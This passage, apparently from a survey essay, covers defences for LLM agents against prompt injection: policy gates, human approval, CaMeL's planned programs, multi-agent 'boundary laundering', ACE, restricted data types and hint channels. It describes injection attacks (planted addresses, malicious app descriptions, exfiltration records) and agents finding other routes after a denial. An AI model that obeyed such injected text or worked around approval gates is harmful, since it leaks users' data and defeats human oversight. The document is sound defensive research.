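VeriWeave Govern treats the planner as untrusted regardless of what the planner has read. Its governance zone is ordinary code that denies an action if any matching rule prohibits it, even if other rules allow it. Otherwise, the code sends the action to a person for review if a rule requires that, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows everything else. The rules specify the type of evidence, so ten weak documents can't replace one approved change ticket. Production releases go to review even when all the paperwork is in order, because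 complete paperwork doesn't mean that an accountable person has accepted the change.

VeriWeave Govern wrongly allowed none of 60,000 synthetic cases, but the benchmark's correct answers follow the same rules that the system enforces, which weakens this evidence. Tests that removed parts of the system are more informative. Without the evidence check, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases.

Two people also labelled 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. The system again allowed nothing unsafe, but it sent 30 cases to review that both people would have allowed. That is 20% of the scenarios and more than a third of the 80 that the people would have allowed. Two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same kind of error equally often when given equivalent policies, which suggests that the policies caused the errors.

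Gemma 4 31B did better on these scenarios, making four errors, none of which allowed an unsafe action. A model with enough context can recognise a harmless action that cautious rules hold back. But Mohsenzadegan and colleagues included adversarial cases only in the synthetic benchmark, on which they did not test Gemma. A designer therefore can't judge from this score whether Gemma could safely replace the rules when an attacker has written part of the request.

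### Human approval as a gate

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that if a policy sends reviewers too many low-risk cases, teams may bypass the gate or approve requests mechanically. They recommend monitoring reviewers' workload and the rate of unnecessary reviews as part of the security system.

A person can notice that a request makes no sense, which a policy limited to actions and resources can't do, but this depends on what the approval prompt shows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask whether to allow the action with no context. Richer displays exist, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, but products seldom use them for commands.

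Even a short, familiar command can do things that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a project's setup script, where approval authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the paper's 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often a prompt prevented damage.

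Sometimes the agent writes the description that the approver reads. Wang uses the term "semantic laundering" for a description that doesn't faithfully disclose the command. If the agent has read a stranger's text, the stranger may influence what the approver reads. A safer gate would build the approval prompt from the action and from trusted records. For the furniture invoice, it could show the supplier's name from the buyer's register and state whether the bank account matches the one on file. The approver's click should then produce an approval bound to exactly what the screen showed.

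Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described reviewing less carefully over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, which makes it a poor reason to grant an agent permanent permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers review less closely as requests accumulate during a session, but leaves this for later studies to test. Interviews and incident reports make approval fatigue plausible, but they don't measure how many bad requests tired reviewers approve.

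To reduce how often people are asked for approval, *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some outright. This requires sorting actions by risk. VeriWeave Govern's results show that fixed rules can send too many actions to people, while a model can miss dangerous ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority. It also notes that deployed coding agents already combine reusable rules with automated review.

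*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents by design look for another way to complete a task after someone denies permission. A person who refuses one command may soon see another with the same effect, perhaps in a less recognisable form. A fixed rule against that effect, enforced after the human decision, would block both commands even if the person gave in and approved the second.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's actions, so that they don't have to catch every mistake in advance. Checkpoints work well for edited files but can't reverse a payment or make a published password secret again, so a reviewer's limited attention is better spent on requests to take actions like those.

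## CaMeL and planning before untrusted content is read

Policy checks and human approvals come after a model has proposed an action, and by then the model may already have read untrusted content. Another approach is to have the model choose its actions from the user's request alone, and bring in untrusted content only while carrying them out. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presented CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind. CaMeL builds on a simpler proposal by Simon Willison.

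### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant with two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools, passes messages between the models and stores untrusted text in numbered variables.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch it, and the controller runs the command and stores the text as variable 1. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize variable 1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as variable 2. Finally, the privileged model issues a command to display variable 2. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary, so an instruction hidden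 in the email can't make it call another tool.

Willison allowed one exception, for answers that ordinary code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Everything else had to stay in a variable. He called his own solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't stop a hijacked quarantined model from writing a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a stranger's website.

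The CaMeL paper found a further gap in the pattern, which protects the choice of action but not the values that the action uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that this gap was new to him. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan to read the notes, extract the two values, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the values, and if someone has planted an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the plan but sends the document to the wrong person, which is the same kind of failure as that of Hardy's compiler.

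### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan as a program before anything else happens. The program is in a restricted version of Python, in which each tool is a function. CaMeL uses Python because language models already write it well.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program step by step. When a step needs a value from untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer to return, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that later steps can use, and doesn't pass it to the privileged model.

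The interpreter tags every variable with where its data came from and who may read it. It also tracks which variables the program computes from others, so an address extracted from the meeting notes still counts as coming from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The CaMeL paper calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's, they describe data and don't grant access to it. They are closer to the integrity labels of the four-level model, but they carry more detail. A label from 0 to 3 can record that a value came from outside, but not that only Bob and one colleague may read it.

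Policies can use either kind of information. A policy might accept only recipients the user already trusts. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, give the example of a policy that blocks an email if it contains private data that the recipient has no right to read. One way to write such a rule is to let $R(x)$ be the set of people allowed to read $x$. If the program computes $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

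$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

and the interpreter sends $y$ to a person $p$ only if $p \in R(y)$. A summary of two confidential files can therefore go only to people who may read both.

The division of labour may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then receive the user's request but not the contents of the notes.

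### Bob's document with and without an injected address

Suppose Bob wants a product plan that its owner has shared with him and one colleague. The email policy allows a document to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it. The privileged model writes a five-step program from the user's request.

| Step | Who does the work | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the meeting notes | Notes tool | The text came from the notes |
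| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The name depends on the notes |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The address depends on the notes |
| Fetch the document | Drive tool | Bob and one colleague may read it |
| Send the document | Email tool, after the policy check | The recipient and document that the check covered |

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model returns Bob's address. The address has an untrusted origin, but this policy only checks whether Bob may read the document. He may, so the interpreter sends the email without interrupting the user.

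Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the notes, and the quarantined model returns an address outside the company. The program stays the same, because the privileged model wrote it before any component opened the notes. At the last step, the interpreter finds that the address doesn't belong to anyone who may read the product plan, and it blocks the email or asks the user. This check doesn't depend on recognising the planted text as an attack, so it would also have stopped the email if Bob really had asked for the plan at a new private address.

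An attacker could instead leave the address alone and change the document's name. If the quarantined model returns the name of a salary list that Bob isn't allowed to read, the policy blocks the email. If it returns the name of last year's product plan, which Bob may read, the email goes out. The policy controls who can receive a document but can't check whether it is the one Bob wanted.

Without a policy, the fixed program would have sent the product plan to the attacker, because the program already included sending an email. The protection that CaMeL adds to the dual-model pattern therefore depends on policies that someone has to write and maintain. The CaMeL paper lists this among its limitations and also mentions approval fatigue, which cautious policies make worse. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through, so he is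 nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

### AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and others published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a bank and a travel service, where an agent works by calling tools. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, and the attacker's instructions appear in the tools' output. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 test cases. Because the tools change the state of the simulation, the benchmark can check separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

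The CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. That is a fair description of how well it stops attacks, but less so of how well it completes tasks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reduced successful attacks from 41.5% to 0.0%, but the agent completed only 30.9% of its tasks, compared with 61.9% without a defence. To save computing time, they allowed the privileged model three attempts instead of ten. They put the original paper's completion rate at about 35%, so the lower limit explains only a small part of the loss.

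CaMeL lowers task success less when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four specialised agents. Running CaMeL inside every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models can probably write programs that handle more of what the tools might return.

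CaMeL is also slower and uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o while testing firewalls, a rival defence that screens what passes between the agent and its tools. With CaMeL, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence, the largest increase of any defence in the comparison. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to the number of stages. The privileged model has to write a program longer than an ordinary tool call, often rewrite it after an error, and call the quarantined model whenever it needs something from untrusted text.

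### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most task failures by CaMeL agents occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a meeting has moved can look up the new room, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already contains a branch for a moved meeting.

Even the format of a tool's output causes trouble, because the privileged model has to write the program before it knows that format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each tool's output to both of their benchmarks, as CaMeL's designers had done in their own tests. In several other cases, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned something close instead, which the program then used as if it were correct.

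How much this matters depends on the request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. A task is fully specified if the request contains everything the agent needs, as when the user asks it to change an address and types the new one. A task is "param-open" if the user names the action but leaves a value to be found, as when asking the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. It is "action-open" if the user leaves the actions themselves to outside content, as when asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

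CaMeL suits the first two kinds of task. Bob's document and the furniture invoice are both param-open. CaMeL is a poor fit for action-open tasks because the user wants the agent to follow instructions on the page, and the program has to be written before anyone knows which tools those instructions require. An undefended agent is also most vulnerable on action-open tasks. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the other two kinds.

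Strict separation can prevent an agent from doing its task. Hu and colleagues tested agents that repair software from strangers' bug reports. The undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs but followed 97.0% of the injected instructions. When the privileged agent could not see the report and received nothing from the quarantined agent, no attack succeeded, but the privileged agent fixed no bugs.

### Information that the interpreter misses

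A fixed program can contain conditional branches. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the whole team if the meeting notes mention a delay, and otherwise to file the notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can decide whether the team gets an email. They can't add a third action, and the user approved both possibilities, so Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this "branch steering" as a breach of the plan. It still gives an attacker some control over a privileged action, and a planner that plans for more situations will create more branches to steer.

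An if-statement can also hide where a value came from. A program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the notes mention redundancies. If they don't, the variable may keep its trusted tag because nothing was copied into it from the notes. Yet its value still depends on the notes, and anyone who sees the "no" learns that they don't mention redundancies. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a criticism by Garby and colleagues, who found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies. Better tracking could fix this, but until then, a policy that relies on the tags may allow something it should block.

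Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak information about private data when it retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on private data, so an observer who can tell that a run failed may learn something about the data, and repeated attempts may reveal more. Peters-Gill and colleagues avoid this leak by not retrying. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this lowers the completion rate, which fell by about four points when they cut the number of attempts from ten to three.

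### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

In many systems, one agent now delegates work to others. Each agent treats its caller as its user, which can turn untrusted data back into instructions even if every agent runs CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents using GPT-5.2. A coordinator was to send Julie a summary of a company's job applicants on Slack. It asked a database agent for the records, had its own quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary in its message to a notification agent. One database record contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans because the record never reached their privileged models. But the notification agent's privileged model treated the coordinator's message, including the summary, as a request from its user, so it planned an extra step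 and the agent emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It is a form of the trust laundering that Cohen and Fogel described. The multi-agent version is hard to prevent through careful configuration. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any such system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, there is some request that lets the data alter the plan. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool's result to be used in a later call, which is a large part of the reason for having several agents.

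The multi-CaMeL extension gives each call between agents two channels. The message channel carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. Everything from a tool goes through the other channel as variables, along with its tags. The notification agent would receive an instruction to send the supplied text to Julie, but that text would never reach its privileged model.

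The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They switched off all the security policies, so the results measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL in each agent | Attacks succeeding with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
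| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The second channel stopped them and lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by only a further 3.2 points on average.

### Tool descriptions as input to the plan

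CaMeL's privileged model needs descriptions of the available tools, including how to call them, to write its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat these descriptions as trusted, which is reasonable if the company that runs the agent wrote them. But many assistants let users install apps from other developers, who write the descriptions.

In *ACE*, a paper at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, Li, Mallick and colleagues showed how such a developer can influence the plan. They attacked IsolateGPT, a system that runs each app in its own isolated environment but lets its planner read all the app descriptions together. In their test, a user who wanted to know a fare had two suitable apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out, and the planner followed it. The user saw only QuickRide's price, with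 no sign that another had been available. Isolating the apps didn't help, because the attack took effect before either app ran.

Their own design, ACE, divides planning into two stages. The first planner receives only the user's request, with no information about which apps are installed. It invents the apps the task would need, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text, and specifies the inputs and outputs of each. It then writes a program that uses these imaginary apps. ACE restricts loops and other constructs so that ordinary code can analyse the program before it runs.

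The second stage finds an installed app for each imaginary one. A filter compares their descriptions. A model then judges each remaining pair separately, so nothing in QuickRide's description can affect whether MetroHail counts as a match. ACE checks the finished program against rules about where information may go, then runs each app in isolation with only the data it needs.

A malicious app can still describe itself well enough to be chosen and then receive whatever the plan sends to that step, so the information rules have to limit the damage. ACE prevents the app from adding steps or removing its competitors. In Li and colleagues' tests, it stopped every attack from two standard benchmarks and their own new attacks. It also scored above 80% on a set of tool-use tasks.

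CaMeL's planner works better with more documentation about its tools, while ACE's planner gets none and plans with apps it makes up. Another model then writes code to match these to the real apps. So far, ACE handles only single requests to standalone apps. These limits are reasonable for an assistant with an open app store, but a company that writes or reviews all its tool descriptions has little reason to accept them.

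### The case for better-trained models

Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted content, or add a detector, usually another model, to screen the content first. Neither requires a new architecture, and recent results for trained models are impressive. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. The older GPT-4.1 had failed in more than a third of cases. On these figures, adding CaMeL to GPT-5.5 would reduce the number of tasks completed without measurably improving security.

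Unlike CaMeL, training lets an agent change its plan in response to new information and doesn't require anyone to write a policy. It can also protect the text of a summary, as well as the choice of tools. Detectors can also use few tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a filter on tool outputs matched or exceeded CaMeL's security on AgentDojo while using about half as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

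*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted adaptive attacks far better than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Some low attack rates have less encouraging explanations, however. In the table, only 2.1% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded, but the model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks and may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.2% came from runs that a cost limit had cut short. Across all its models, an average of 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was only 8.4%, but its success on users' tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an agent that resists an injection may still fail to complete its task.

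### Adaptive attacks and repeated attempts

AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed text, and a model or detector can learn to recognise it. Real attackers can revise their text when it fails. Ma and colleagues therefore built an attacker that sees only whether each attempt succeeded and uses another model to improve the next attempt. They tested ten defences against it, giving it six rounds for each goal.

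PIGuard, a detector that two members of the team helped create, blocked every standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacker's attacks succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% under standard attacks to 33.4% under adaptive ones. PIGuard also removed harmless content that agents needed, which cut task completion by between a quarter and a half. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, since rephrasing an injection doesn't change where a value came from, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

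Ma and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which stronger attackers had success rates above 90% against many published defences. These attackers knew the defence, had access to the model's weights and could use large amounts of computing power. People often helped to generate the attacks, so the figure describes a worst case that few criminals could reproduce against a commercial model.

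A public competition better shows what skilled people can do without access to a model's internals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To succeed, participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep its final answer from revealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

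A rate of 0.5% looks low until an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$ and 200 attempts, this comes to about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and some scenarios were harder than others, so this is only an illustration. But the competition gives some support to the basic idea, because successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

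The attackers had an advantage because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The models are also at least a generation old. The organisers have kept running new rounds, which should make it harder for developers to train against a fixed set of attacks. The most recent round was in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

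### Why training cannot settle what is authorised

Willison objects to probabilistic defences because "in application security 99% is a failing grade", since attackers look for the remaining 1%. Bhattarai and Vu argue that even a model with excellent judgment can lack the information it needs to decide. For example, whether a sender may order a payment depends on the company's rules and the sender's identity, and neither is a property of the words in the email. A system that provides this information through a separate, authenticated channel has already added a component outside the model.

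They consider outside enforcement necessary when an agent has all three parts of what they call the "Lethal Trifecta": untrusted input, access to private data and a way to act on the outside world. When an agent has all three, its security depends on whether an attacker can find text that works. They accept that training reduces the number of successful attacks.

CaMeL's guarantee is conditional, because its interpreter misses some dependencies and its policies may be wrong. Neither CaMeL nor a model trained to resist attacks offers certainty, but their failures may differ in how easily they can be fixed. A programmer who learns that CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a value can correct the code and stop that attack, whereas a trained model's failure may have no equally specific fault to correct.

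Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent lets the quarantined agent send short hints to the privileged one, and relies on a detector and the model's own resistance to keep them harmless. With hints of up to 100 characters, it fixed as many bugs as an undefended agent. An adaptive attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%), but never when the team ran each of those 11 cases five more times. They attribute the 11 successes to randomness in the model's text generation, so a developer who reran one of these cases might see nothing wrong.

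The argument for enforcement is therefore strong when an agent can do something irreversible, such as pay an invoice or publish a release. Enforcement requires a check outside the model, but not a complete plan written in advance. Two other defences in Ma and colleagues' tests restrict an agent's tool calls as it works. Progent limits them to what the user's request calls for, and ROPE accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace that value to the user. Even for action-open tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time against either defence, and neither lowered task completion by more than seven points. Ma and colleagues developed ROPE themselves, so its results need independent confirmation. Still, the comparison suggests that much of CaMeL's loss of task completion comes from planning before reading untrusted content, and that designs that check actions later could avoid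 it.

No design of this kind protects everything an agent produces. A policy can stop an assistant from emailing the product plan to a stranger, but it can't easily stop a hijacked quarantined model from giving the user a false summary of the meeting. Users still depend on the model's training to prevent that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), whom Willison quotes, think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They recommend asking which more limited agents can be useful and still resist attack. An agent that pays only invoices matching a purchase order is a good candidate, unlike one that carries out any instructions it finds on a web page.

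## Data types and labels that limit what crosses a boundary

A privileged model that receives no information from untrusted content can't follow instructions hidden in it, but often can't complete its task either. The strictly separated agent that Hu and colleagues tested resisted every attack but fixed no bugs, because it had no information about what was broken. Some information has to cross the boundary, so the designer must decide how much, in what form, and what the privileged side may do with it.

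Stronger isolation doesn't settle what data may cross a boundary. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux tool that confines each command an agent runs, without needing administrator rights. The Linux kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. A small supervising process handles decisions that depend on events, such as which host a program tries to contact. A task can run as a chain of stages with different rules, so that one stage reads private files without network access and the next has network access but can't open those files.

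Sandlock's behavior matched the policy in all ten checks, which included a read outside the permitted folders and a connection to an unlisted host. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. Running the same trivial command in Docker, a common container system, took about 44 times as long, which matters for an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute.

But Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock limits a stage's capabilities, not the content it passes on, so a hijacked stage can still influence the next one. In the furniture example, Sandlock could keep the payment credential from the stage that reads email, but that stage could still report an amount of €48,000. Wang and Zheng also leave it to the designer to divide the task sensibly, because Sandlock enforces the division without checking it.

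### Values that cannot hold a sentence

One way to restrict the content is to ban text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the quarantined agent can read anything but return only four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. The agent can combine these in records and short lists. Most model providers offer a feature that forces a reply to fit such a format. The quarantined agent can also put text in a variable that the privileged agent passes along without reading, as in Willison's pattern.

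The guarantee is that no text written by an attacker, and therefore no written instruction, reaches the privileged agent. It depends on limits as well as types, because a long enough list of numbers can spell out a message. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason. Every number needs a range for the same reason, although their general definition of the number types doesn't set one.

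They built three agents that need to learn something from strangers' text:

- A shopping agent reads product reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews.
- A calendar agent negotiates a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots, and the privileged agent compares them with the user's calendar.
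- A bug-fixing agent receives a category of bug, an estimate of how extensive the fix will be, and a list of places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, a first and last line, and a role chosen from a list, such as "suspected source of the bug". A planner that hasn't read the bug report writes three plans from this. A judge model that has read the report then returns only the number of the best plan.

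| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, with types | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The small gains in the first two rows are probably noise, since they amount to three shopping requests out of 500 and one meeting out of 100. The loss in the third row is real, as the protected agent fixed 42 fewer of the 180 bugs than the undefended agent did, a drop of about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports, which often explain what the user expected to happen. The format was also hard to design, and the bug-fixing version took considerable testing on a separate set of issues.

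The zeros follow from the design. They cover attacks in which the agent obeyed an injected instruction, such as one to create an extra file. They exclude cases in which a hijacked quarantined model returns false values, which the team treats as a different kind of attack. In the shopping agent, the median gives some protection against false values because one wrong score among many barely changes it, but a seller who writes most of the reviews can still control it.

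### How much a field can carry

A field with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For the last row of this table, I assume the 95 printable characters of a basic English keyboard.

| Field | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice among eight labels | 8 | 3 bits |
| Review score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | $95^{200}$ | about 1,314 bits |

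The eight labels limit an attacker to eight outcomes that the designer has already considered, while 200 characters leave room for requests the designer never thought of. A request to pay a named company a particular sum into a particular account fits in about 100 characters.

How the agent interprets the bits matters as well as how many there are. Suppose a repository has 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each. A file number takes 12 bits and two line numbers take 20, so a list of ten places in the code carries 320 bits, about a quarter as much as the text field. An attacker can use those bits to send the bug-fixing agent to the wrong code, but the agent reads them as locations, not sentences. This is safe only if the code at those locations is trustworthy, because the agent will read it in full. If an attacker has already put an instruction in a comment in the repository, the list can lead the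 agent to it.

### Short hints in place of types

Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent allows text to cross the boundary, but only a little at a time. Before each action, the quarantined model (the Explore Agent) reads everything the privileged model (the Safe Agent) has done so far and may send it a short hint. Because the Explore Agent has this history, the hint only needs to contain the information missing for the next step, not a summary of the whole bug report.

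Hu and colleagues express the aim as

$$\min_{H} \; D\big(\pi(T, H, I),\, \pi(T, U, I)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |H| \le b$$

where $T$ is the trusted information, $U$ the untrusted content, $I$ the Safe Agent's history, $H$ the hint and $b$ its maximum length. $\pi$ gives the action that an agent would choose from the information in brackets, and $D$ measures how far two actions differ. The best hint therefore makes the Safe Agent act as an undefended agent would have acted on the user's task. The system doesn't actually solve this equation. It asks the Explore Agent for such a hint, enforces the length limit and runs a detector over the result.

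With hints of up to 100 characters, the defended agent fixed 62.5% of bugs, compared with 61.2% for the undefended agent, and none of the standard attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, with up to 200 characters, the defended agent completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent, and the attack success rate fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. However, completion of AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On 60 customer-management and finance tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 95.0% with or without the defence, while successful attacks fell from six (10.0%) to two (3.3%).

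Unlike the type restriction, this design offers no formal guarantee, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that a message short enough to pass the limit and harmless enough to pass the detector won't persuade a strong model to do something harmful. The Explore Agent did nothing to stop their adaptive attack, and in a separate test it copied the attacker's text into its hint every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 full runs, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of those 57, or about one in five.

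The limit also applies to each hint, not to the whole task, so an agent that takes 50 steps could receive 5,000 characters. Longer hints made attacks more likely to succeed. They also improved task completion, though the team measured completion for this comparison on only 20 bugs. At hint limits of 50 and 100 characters, running both agents cost about twice as much as running one.

Both bug-fixing experiments used GPT-5.2 on selections from the same benchmark, and the two teams overlap. The selections and attacks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but allowing short text seems to recover most of what the restricted types lost. I would allow it for an agent whose patches a person reviews line by line. If the agent can publish a release on its own, I would keep the restricted types and accept that it will fix fewer bugs.

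### When one bit is enough to do harm

Types stop instructions from crossing a boundary, but they don't make answers true. Suppose the company that ordered the forty chairs replaces its record checks by asking the quarantined model whether the invoice is approved. The yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so no instruction can cross. But the supplier's email may claim that the finance director has approved the invoice, or contain a hidden instruction that makes the model answer yes. The pipeline then pays, and the company loses €48,000.

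In the four-level model, a type check is a form check. It can raise the answer, a well-formed yes, to level 1, but payment needs level 3. To fix this, the pipeline can ask the quarantined model for something that the match gate can check against the buyer's records, such as the order number.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this broader problem data injection. The attacker supplies false or harmful information, and the agent acts on it while trying to help the user. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. The agent finds a fake project page whose guide installs malicious software. Because the user asked the agent to follow the guide, even a model trained to obey only its user could still install the software.

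Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) distinguishes two forms of the problem. Untrusted data may end up in a tool's arguments, as when an attacker's false news story goes into an email, or it may determine what the agent does next, as the installation guide does. PFI follows Willison's pattern by giving the trusted part of the agent an identifier in place of any untrusted text, and adds guardrails that check for untrusted data entering privileged operations. It thus belongs with the designs that hide content, but it also checks how that content is used.

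Kim and colleagues measured how often agents completed tasks while resisting attacks. This rate rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% for a protected one on AgentDojo, and from 2.63% to 67.79% on a set of operating-system tasks. No attacks succeeded against the protected agent on either set, but it still failed to complete about 44% of the AgentDojo tasks.

### Labels on each field in FIDES

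*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that more systematically checks how data is used. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, a two-value scheme that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes as standard. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When FIDES combines data, integrity follows the minimum rule and the list of readers shrinks as it does in CaMeL.

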